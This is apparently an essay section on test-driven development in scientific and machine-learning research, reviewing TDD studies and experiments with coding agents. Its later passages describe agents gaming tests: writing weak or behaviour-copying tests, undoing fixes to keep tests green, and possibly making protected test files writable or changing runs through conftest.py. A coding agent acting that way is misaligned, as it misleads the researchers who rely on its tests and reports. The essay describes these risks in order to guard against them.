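Most of these figures concern testing in general. Aziz Nanthaamornphong and Jeffrey Carver surveyed computational scientists about TDD itself, recruiting them partly through an open call, Software Carpentry's *Test-Driven Development in Scientific Computing* (2014). Scientists who used TDD said it made software more reliable and reduced problems early in a project. They also said it took a lot of effort and did not suit every project, and that the hardest part was writing a good test, especially for parallel programs. BSSw describes the overall verdict as mixed.

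That verdict comes from people who had adopted TDD. Scientists who tried it and soon gave up were less likely to take part, so the survey probably overstates the benefits and understates the difficulties. Only controlled experiments can show whether writing the tests first caused the improvement.

In *A Scientific Approach to Developing Scientific Software* (2019), Gregory Watson reports having written unit tests for years, but usually after finishing the main code. Switching to TDD was hard because, Watson writes, "I can no longer rely on my observation" of what the code does. Writing a test first means working out how a future feature might behave and how to recognise a correct version of it. Watson thinks this takes considerable training, whereas testing afterwards is a natural extension of ordinary programming.

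The problem is less severe for a scorer than Watson's account might suggest, because the researcher can observe the model before writing any scoring code. The researcher can collect, say, 30 replies, mark them by hand and turn them into test cases. The tests still come before the scorer, and they include the commas and stray dollar signs that nobody would have anticipated. If the researcher instead ran an untested scorer first and copied its marks into the tests, the tests would preserve the scorer's mistakes. Watson quotes William Caputo, a programmer with 18 years' experience of TDD, who makes a similar compromise by trying things out before writing the first failing test.

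People who say they use TDD often do something looser. *Unit Testing, Model Validation, and Biological Simulation*, by Sarma, Jacobs and colleagues, describes testing in OpenWorm, a project that simulates a roundworm. It advocates TDD but reports that developers write some tests before the code and others alongside it or shortly after. *Studying Test-Driven Development and its Retainment Over a Six-month Time Span* (2021) cites research that found TDD in only 12% of the projects that claimed to use it. *Why Research on Test-Driven Development is Inconclusive?* (2020) cites a finding that only 2.2% of programming sessions with test runs followed a strict TDD pattern. Both percentages are for software developers generally, but scientists probably don't describe their own habits much more accurately.

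### What machine-learning developers find difficult

For *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects*, Bernardo, da Costa and colleagues (2025) surveyed contributors to 47 open-source projects. They invited 5,007 people, and 155 replied (3.1%). One open question asked what makes machine-learning code hard to test. The table gives the four most common themes in the 133 answers.

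| Theme | Mentions | Specific difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Test complexity | 56 | Performance metrics (8), complex assertions (7), unsuitable oracles (5) |
| Reproducibility and platforms | 41 | Non-determinism (32) |
| Data | 31 | Dependence on data (12), large volumes (6) |
| Computing resources | 26 | Long running times (11), need for a GPU (7) |

Only five mentions concern oracles, whereas not knowing the right answer was by far the most common reason research-software developers gave for their trouble with expected outputs. This may be partly because many of the machine-learning respondents maintain libraries such as scikit-learn, where a function usually has a definite specification. Other respondents seem to describe the same problem in different words. One complained that tests of a model check its accuracy, which is less clear-cut than passing or failing. Bernardo and colleagues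 also warn that a difficulty may come up often because it is easy to remember.

Non-determinism, the most common specific complaint, mainly affects tests that train a model and then check how good it is, not tests of the surrounding code. The need for a GPU is less of an obstacle for a lone researcher than for a shared project. The servers that run a shared project's tests often don't have a GPU, but someone who fine-tunes models already has access to one and can run the tests there.

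One respondent described a full test much like the fine-tuning project's system test. The respondent's test reads and processes artificial raw data from disk, trains a model on an artificial task until it stops improving, and then evaluates the model. The respondent complained that this takes a long time because every step uses the real production tools. The fine-tuning project's test is quick because its model is tiny.

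### Whether the tests form a pyramid

In the survey of research-software developers, 116 people used unit tests, 86 used integration tests and 72 used system tests. These figures fall in the same order as the layers of Teschner's pyramid, but they count people rather than tests. A developer with one unit test and 50 system tests adds one to both the unit-test and system-test figures, so a group of projects with inverted pyramids could produce the same results.

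If the numbers of tests do follow the same order, test speed may not be the reason. Eisty and colleagues suggest that research developers may neglect system tests partly because they don't know what the output should be. They cite a survey of commercial developers in which system tests took most of the testing budget. A researcher with many unit tests and no system test may therefore have skipped system testing because it was difficult, and will not notice faults in the connections between components.

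The available repository figures describe automation and coverage, but not how many tests cover single functions and how many cover whole runs. Bernardo and colleagues report that only 37% of 4,031 machine-learning projects on GitHub used continuous integration. Their earlier comparison of 93 machine-learning projects with 92 others found that medium-sized machine-learning projects tended to have lower test coverage. The only direct count of tests at each level in Teschner's review, which covered five agile projects, found no test pyramid.

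Repositories are also a poor guide to how one person tests. A test file shows that someone kept a test, but not that they ran it before the experiment in the paper. A researcher may also check a mask by hand in a scratch file and then delete the file. A project without continuous integration may still have a good test suite that its author runs on a laptop.

### Tests inside notebooks

Much exploratory machine-learning work happens in notebooks, documents that mix code with its output and let the user run pieces of code, called cells, in any order. A cell can therefore depend on a value left over from code the user has since changed or deleted. *Automated Assertion Generation and Regression Testing for Machine Learning Notebooks* (Yao, Nimje and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.4 million notebooks in which fewer than 25% ran without an error and only 4% reproduced the expected results.

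The NBTest tool lets a researcher attach checks to individual notebook cells. A failed check does not stop the notebook, so the researcher can keep exploring. An accompanying program writes the checks automatically by running the notebook 30 times with different random seeds, recording properties of the data, the model and the scores, and turning these into assertions. The researcher has to do almost nothing, which removes much of the usual objection to testing exploratory code.

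For values that vary between runs, the program sets the tolerance with Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance:

P(|X − μ| ≥ kσ) ≤ 1/k²

Here μ is the mean of X and σ is its standard deviation. Yao and colleagues recommend a confidence level of 99%, so 1/k² = 0.01 and k = 10. If a model's accuracy has a standard deviation of one point between seeds, the check accepts anything within ten points of the mean. False alarms will be very rare, but a new fault that adds five points to the accuracy will pass.

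Yao and colleagues generated 21,542 assertions for 585 notebooks from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, and planted faults in the notebooks. The assertions caught 86% of the faults in data but only 56% of those in code. About 85% of the assertions check properties of the data, which helps explain the gap. The assertions caught a missing `zero_grad()`, which the fine-tuning project's tests missed, in 42% of cases, though there were only 19 such cases.

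The assertions also failed on 370 of 531 older versions of the notebooks (70%). Yao and colleagues treat these failures as regressions because they assume the latest version is the most reliable. But an assertion can also fail on an older version because the notebook's author later deliberately chose a different model. The 70% failure rate is therefore better evidence that the assertions detect changes than that they detect bugs.

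The program has to assume that the current notebook is correct, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, so in the arithmetic example it would preserve the comma fault. It is most useful after the researcher has checked the scorer in some other way. Thirty repetitions are also too slow and expensive for real fine-tuning. Training nanochat takes four hours and costs $100, so thirty runs of that size would take five days and cost $3,000. The researcher would have to generate the assertions from a much smaller run.

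### When exploratory code can go untested

Some research code probably shouldn't have tests. Suppose a researcher wonders whether shorter training examples would help. They write a 15-line script to filter the data, do a small training run that takes ten minutes, and use the result to decide what to try next. They may never run the script again. Writing a test for it could easily take longer than the experiment, and if the result is surprising, the researcher will want a different filter and the test will be out of date within the hour.

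Even advocates of testing accept part of this argument. Sarma and colleagues write that unit tests add work with little or no return for extremely small projects, but they support this with a hypothetical graph, not measurements. Code without tests can still get careful attention. O'Brien and colleagues cite observations of experienced computational scientists who treated their code with considerable suspicion but used nothing a software engineer would call a test, and note that some scientists deliberately put off validation while exploring.

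The argument depends on the script having one use and on a wrong result costing little. A simple calculation shows how much these conditions matter. Let t be the hours needed to write a test and keep it up to date, p the chance that it exposes a fault the researcher would otherwise miss, n the number of times the researcher uses the code, and c the hours lost per use if the fault remains. The test is worth writing if

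p · n · c > t

Suppose a test takes half an hour to write and has a 10% chance of exposing a fault. For a script that runs once and would waste one hour if it were wrong, the expected saving is 0.1 hours, so the test isn't worthwhile. For a scorer that runs 20 times and would waste two hours each time, the expected saving is four hours. A test can also be worthwhile for a script that runs only once if the script's result determines how the researcher spends the next 100 hours, because the expected saving is then ten hours. Frequent changes to the specification increase the time spent on the test, since the researcher has to rewrite it each time.

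A practical rule is to test a script only once a second experiment needs it, its output is going into a paper, or its result would lead the researcher to start or abandon a substantial piece of work. Under this rule the scorer needs tests from the first day, because even a simple before-and-after comparison uses it twice. The loss mask and the checkpoint code usually need them too. Their intended behavior rarely changes when an experiment gives an unexpected result, so the objection about changing specifications mostly applies to other code, such as data filters, trial prompts and plots.

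Researchers often reuse code. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, 35.6% of respondents said that their research group reused their code "most of the time" or "always", and 9.5% said the same of scientists outside the group. These answers cover all kinds of research code, and people may reuse throwaway scripts much less. *Automated and manual testing as part of the research software development process* (2022), which describes a software framework from the German Aerospace Center, notes that software from an internal project can come to serve many later projects while a few of its original developers still maintain it.

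The rule works only if the researcher notices when a script stops being disposable. Gringras's scorer, for example, which misread "I" as an answer, was written only for a side comparison. The change is easy to recognise when the researcher copies a function into a second script or types a number into a draft. By then the exploratory run has produced real output, and the researcher can mark some of it by hand to use as the first test cases.

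## Controlled experiments on writing tests first, by people and by coding agents

A researcher who decides that a scorer needs tests still has to decide when to write them. Evidence that tests reduce defects does not show that writing them before the code helps, and much of the research that people cite in favour of TDD does not separate the effect of having tests from the effect of writing them first.

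### Having tests and writing them first

The Microsoft comparison that Teschner cites, which found 20.9% fewer defects for 30% more development time, concerns only the first effect. It comes from Williams, Kudrjavets and Nagappan (2009), *On the Effectiveness of Unit Test Automation at Microsoft*. After the team adopted automated unit tests, the number of users grew tenfold and the defects they reported grew 2.9-fold, a 71% fall in reported defects per user. Some fall would be expected anyway, because new users often run into faults that others have already reported. The team may also have improved for reasons unrelated to testing.

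Nagappan and colleagues studied TDD in four teams, three at Microsoft and one at IBM. According to InfoQ's *TDD Improves Quality* (2009), they paired each team with one that didn't use TDD but worked on the same product, in the same languages and under the same higher-level manager. None of the teams knew about the study while they worked. According to the table in Kelly's *Study on benefits of TDD*, defect density (defects per amount of code) was 39% lower for the TDD team than for its comparison team at IBM, and 62%, 76% and 91% lower at Microsoft. The teams estimated that development took 15% to 35% longer with TDD.

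These are large effects in real products, but Aranda (2012) points out in *Realizing quality improvement through test driven development* that the Microsoft teams had chosen TDD themselves. Teams that volunteer for a demanding practice may be more careful in other ways. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of writing tests first from the effects of the number of tests or of working in short cycles.

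The right comparison for measuring the effect of writing tests first is iterative test-last development, in which the programmer works in equally short cycles but writes each test just after the code it covers. *A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development* (Santos, Vegas and colleagues, 2020) lists 36 earlier studies of TDD and quality, and only five of them make this comparison. Most of the others compare TDD with a "waterfall" process that leaves testing until the whole program exists. The effect can be calculated for four of the five. In three of those, quality with TDD was between 3% worse and 2.5% better, and in the fourth it was 96% better.

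Santos and colleagues then ran 12 experiments of their own, with 352 students and 59 professionals, all new to TDD. Each participant worked alone for two and a half hours on a small program, such as one that scores a game of bowling. The researchers measured quality as the percentage of their own hidden tests that the program passed. These tests were fairly thorough. They caught 82% and 94% of the faults planted in correct solutions to the two main tasks.

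On average, programs written test-first scored 7.1 percentage points lower than programs written test-last, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.5 points lower to 0.3 points higher. Results varied widely. TDD scored 29 points lower at one university and 17 points higher at a company with eight participants. In the company experiments, everyone used the test-last method before TDD, so any practice effect should have favoured TDD.

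The task made more difference than the order of writing tests and code. The specification for the bowling program divides the work into small pieces, while the one for the other main task, a vehicle that moves on a grid, does not. At one university, the average score was 50% on the bowling program and 11% on the vehicle. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that a detailed specification helps more than a rule about whether to write tests or code first.

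Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues (2016), in *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process*, tried to find out which part of TDD matters. They recorded 39 professionals at two companies during programming exercises, which gave 82 usable records, and measured four properties of each: the length of the cycles, how much that length varied, the share of cycles that began with a test, and the share spent on tidying. Their final regression for quality, on a scale from 0 to 100, was

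Q = 77.7 − 0.34G − 0.43U − 0.25R

where G is cycle length in minutes, U is the variation in length, and R is the percentage of cycles spent on tidying. The share of test-first cycles dropped out because it added almost nothing to the prediction. Shortening the cycles from 50 minutes to eight goes with a gain of about 14 points, but going from ten minutes to five goes with less than two.

The equation explains only 12% of the variation in quality, and the term for U is not statistically significant. Nobody assigned participants to long or short cycles, so the better programmers may have simply worked in smaller steps. The data also include little strict TDD, since in half of the records a third of cycles or fewer began with a test. Still, the result agrees with the 12 experiments. It supports the easily adopted practice of working in small steps and testing each one before starting the next,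 without worrying much if the test comes second.

### What carries over to one researcher

The experiments resemble a lone researcher's work in some ways. Participants worked alone, and the experimenters' own solution to one task was 295 lines long, about the size of a scorer with its supporting code. But participants had a complete specification and had learned TDD only days earlier. They also never had to change the program later, when their old tests could have helped them.

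The company teams did maintain their software, sometimes for years. But in a team, tests also protect each programmer's code from everyone else's changes, and a single author needs less of that protection. The review by Santos and colleagues fits this explanation, since the most favourable results came from teams, whereas studies of solo programmers ranged from 33% worse to 96% better. A researcher working alone will probably see a smaller improvement than the Microsoft teams' 62% to 91%.

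Perhaps the best reason for a researcher to write tests early is that they haven't yet seen a result they want to protect. None of these experiments could detect this benefit, because a student programming a bowling game has no stake in the final score. The tests can be written after the code, as long as they exist before the first real run. Someone who writes an extractor and tests it five minutes later gets the same protection. They don't see the test fail first, but they can break the code on purpose and check that the test fails.

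### Agents that receive tests and agents that write them

Coding agents now write much of the code in many research projects. An agent is a language model that can edit files, run commands and respond to the results, so it can follow the TDD cycle by itself. The case for agents using TDD is partly different from the case for people using it, because an agent doesn't get tired of writing tests and has no habits to unlearn.

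Giving a model tests along with the request seems to help. *Leveraging Test Driven Development with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which Mathews and Nagappan (a different Nagappan) found that including test cases raised success rates on coding benchmarks. This is expected, because a test case also specifies what the code should do. For example, a test case can show whether "1,200" should match "1200", which the instruction "Mark the answer correct if it matches the key" leaves unclear.

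*From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) tested several TDD procedures on 20 web-application tasks. With the model held constant, both a minimal agent and a full-featured one had higher average accuracy under every procedure than without TDD. The feedback came from a model that judged whether the application passed, and some of its verdicts were wrong. In those cases, the agent repaired things that already worked, the same tests alternated between passing and failing, and the agent used up its feedback allowance before reaching the real defects. A wrong test does more damage with an agent than with a person, who might notice that the feedback makes no sense.

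Less evidence supports telling an agent to write its own tests first. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark has 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, with one set of tests for the fix and another for behaviour the fix should not change. In a third set-up, the agent also received a map of which existing tests its changes might affect.

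| Instructions | Tasks solved | Patches submitted | Patches that broke an existing test | Existing tests broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about TDD | 31 | 86 | 26 | 562 of 9,245 (6.1%) |
| Write tests first | 31 | 75 | 25 | 799 of 8,040 (9.9%) |
| Write tests first, with the map | 29 | 74 | 25 | 155 of 8,536 (1.8%) |

Alonso and colleagues conclude that instructions to write tests first are counterproductive without the map, but their own figures make this doubtful. Four patches that failed every existing test account for 683 of the 799 failures in the second row, and two such patches account for 402 of the 562 in the first. Without these six patches, the second row has 116 failures and the first has 160, so the agent with TDD instructions did slightly better. The six patches were for five tasks, and the agent with the map submitted no patch for four of those tasks. The number of patches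 that broke something is almost the same in all three rows. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that the instructions do harm, but they didn't help the agent solve more tasks either.

A larger experiment tested whether agents benefit from writing tests at all. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) first examined records of six models from late 2025 on all 500 tasks. GPT-5.2 created test files in 2.4% of its attempts and solved 71.8% of the tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Because the models differ in many ways, Chen and colleagues then reran four of them with instructions that encouraged or discouraged new test files. Depending on the model, the agent changed its behaviour as requested on 37% to 93% of tasks. The number of tasks solved changed by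 0 to 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant. For three of the models, the number of calls or the amount of text processed changed substantially.

This is probably because the agents had other ways to find out whether their code worked. The projects already had tests written by people, and an agent can run a few lines of code and look at the output. The test files the agents wrote contained more print statements than assertions, so the agents seem to have used them mainly to see what the code was doing. The result is less reassuring for a new fine-tuning project, which has no existing tests. It also covers only how tests affect the agent's work during one task, whereas a researcher keeps the tests and runs them on later versions of the scorer.

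### Passing the tests without doing the job

An agent's code can pass every test and still be wrong or unusable. Alonso and colleagues cite a finding by METR that project maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass SWE-bench's tests. This doesn't mean that the agents cheated, since maintainers reject working code for many reasons, including poor style. But a lone researcher has no maintainer to review the code, so the tests may be the only check it gets.

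TDD makes the problem more likely, because its second step allows any code that makes the test pass. In the fine-tuning project, all four stub models write "The answer is B." or the same sentence with another letter. An extractor that accepts only that sentence, full stop included, gives every stub its correct score. But it would reject "**The answer is B**", and most real models very often write answers like that. An agent might write such an extractor without trying to deceive anyone, since the tests are its most precise description of the job.

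A high pass rate can also be misleading when the suite contains many tests of old behaviour. *MLOps-Bench* (Tran, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on changes to real machine-learning projects, such as adding a data check or saving extra information with a model. The best agent passed 68.7% of the tests but completed only 31.2% of the tasks. Of the 1,299 tests, 736 check that existing behaviour stays the same, so an agent that changed nothing should already pass about 57%. Even when an agent reports that 95% of tests pass, the researcher needs to know which tests fail.

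Tran and colleagues guard against easy tests by writing two solutions to each task, a correct one and a plausible but incomplete one, such as a release check that never fails. They reject a task unless some of its tests fail on the incomplete solution and pass on the correct one. The fine-tuning project follows the same principle by pairing each test with a faulty version of the code.

### Weak assertions and recorded mistakes

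*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which 42.9% of code changes made with agents included tests, compared with 40.0% of those made by people alone. When code and tests changed together, agents more often added new tests, and people more often edited or deleted old ones. If there is a shortage, it is of tests that can distinguish correct code from incorrect code.

One part of a test calls the function with chosen inputs, and the other, the oracle, checks the result. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 178 publications, found that models can usually get a test to run, because they can read the error message and try again. Getting the oracle right remains an open problem, and error messages don't help with it.

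A weak assertion is one that many wrong programs would also satisfy. This test of the extractor has one:

```python
def test_extractor_returns_an_option():
    reply = "The answer is B. Option C is tempting, but it ignores friction."
    assert extract(reply) in ("A", "B", "C", "D")
```

The faulty extractor from the fine-tuning project returns "C" and passes the test, as does a function that always returns "A". Requiring `extract(reply) == "B"` catches both, but a function that always returns "B" still passes, so the suite needs at least one more reply with a different answer.

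The second kind of bad test is perfectly strict. Suppose the researcher asks an agent to write tests for an existing scorer, which compares the answer and the key as plain strings. The agent runs the scorer on a few inputs, sees that it rejects "1,200" when the key is "1200", and writes:

```python
def test_commas_do_not_match():
    assert not is_correct("1,200", "1200")
```

This test records what the code does instead of what it should do. It is worse than no test, because it will fail when somebody fixes the fault, and an agent told to keep all tests passing may then undo the fix. Writing the tests before the code leaves the agent no output to copy, which is a better argument for test-first work with agents than any of the measured effects. The agent can still write a wrong test if it starts from the mistaken assumption that the two strings should differ.

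*ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes automatic checks that would find the weak assertion. The system generates tests for programs that an agent must rebuild without seeing the source code. It looks for tests that fail on the original program, give different results on repeated runs, pass on a dummy program, or assert too little, and sends them back for repair. A researcher can run the dummy check in a minute by replacing the body of `extract` with `return "B"` and seeing which tests still pass.

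None of these checks would catch the comma test. Yang and colleagues have an original program that is correct by definition, so their tests should record its behaviour. In a research project, the program being recorded may itself be wrong, so the expected values have to come from somewhere else. The quickest way to review them is to have the agent list every test as an input and an expected result. A researcher who skims 40 such lines has a good chance of noticing one that expects the answer 1,200 to be marked wrong when the key is 1200.

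### The researcher specifies and the agent develops

When an agent writes the code, the roles of developer and user, which Teschner's template assigns to one person, are separate again. The researcher's role is closer to that of the client in a commercial project, who says what the program should do and decides whether to accept it. The researcher can also do part of the outside tester's job.

This suggests a division of labour in which the researcher supplies everything that determines what counts as correct.

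| Part of the project | Researcher | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer | Marks real replies by hand; decides how to treat commas and unreadable answers | Writes the extraction and marking code |
| Loss mask | States which tokens count; approves the labels for a few conversations | Writes the code and compares every conversation with the official template |
| Training step | Works out one small step on paper; sets the tolerance | Writes the step and traces any mismatch |
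| Checkpoints | Requires a resumed run to match an uninterrupted one | Writes the saving and loading code; runs the comparison |
| Real run | Decides beforehand what would invalidate it; reads the replies | Runs the checks and reports every failure |

The agent can also write its own tests in a separate folder. These help it work and may catch mistakes, but they don't count towards acceptance until the researcher has read their expected values.

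The acceptance rules, such as a score of exactly 1 for the always-right stub, should need no interpretation. Plumbline similarly uses fixed rules for the agent's checks and has a person confirm each problem. The agent should also be unable to change the rules. Making the test files read-only is not enough if the agent can run commands, because it may be able to make them writable again. With pytest, a `conftest.py` file elsewhere in the project can also change which tests run or how they run. It is safer to copy only the agent's source code into a clean folder, add the researcher's own copy of the tests and settings, and run the tests there.

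The researcher can also hold some cases back, as Santos and colleagues did with their participants. For example, the agent might see 20 of 30 hand-marked replies. If its scorer mishandles one real reply in five, there is an 89% chance that it gets at least one of the ten hidden replies wrong. This works only while the agent hasn't seen those ten, so if the researcher pastes a failing reply into the conversation, the researcher needs to mark another to replace it.

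If the researcher makes an arithmetic error in the hand-calculated step, the test will be wrong, and an agent trying to pass it may change correct code until it gives the wrong number. The agent's instructions should therefore let it stop and argue that a test is mistaken. The researcher then decides whether to change the test.

Yang and colleagues built a stricter version of this division. One agent, the analyst, explores the original program and records its behavior, and the system freezes that record. Another agent, the implementer, writes the new program from the record without access to the original. The analyst then compares the two programs but cannot edit the code. A Qwen model passed 55.7% of hidden tests with this procedure, up from 34.9%. The procedure also includes rounds of revision and recovery from failed builds, so the separation of roles may account for only part of the gain.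 The analyst also has a working program to consult, which a researcher doesn't have.

### Knowing what to test in code one did not write

One objection to this arrangement is that people learn what can go wrong with a program by writing it. A programmer who writes the loss mask by hand has to decide how to handle padding, and so discovers that the tokenizer pads with the end token and that this needs a test. A researcher who only tells an agent to "train on the replies" may never learn that the problem exists, because the agent settles it one way or the other in a single line of code.

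The objection is right about faults that come from implementation details, but it is weaker for black-box tests, which compare inputs with outputs and assume no knowledge of the code. A researcher can notice that a weight is 1.2 when it should be 1.3 without knowing how PyTorch combines a column with a flat list. Similarly, someone who doesn't know about padding can find a missing end token by comparing the output with the official chat template. Most of the useful expected values for these pipelines come from outside the code, from real replies, published templates and arithmetic on paper.

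For the rest, the researcher can ask the agent to list each decision that the specification left open, with an example input and what the program does with it. A typical entry might be "If a reply states two answers, the program takes the last." The researcher then approves or rejects each entry, and the important ones become tests. The list doesn't replace reading the code, because the agent can leave out decisions, particularly those it made without considering an alternative. But the mask, the loss and the scorer may total about a hundred lines, which is short enough for a researcher to read before publishing the result.

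Fault injection catches some of what the reading misses. The agent can delete or alter one line at a time and report which lines can be changed without making any test fail. The researcher can then ask what those lines are for, even without having written them. In the fine-tuning project, the report would include `opt.zero_grad()`.
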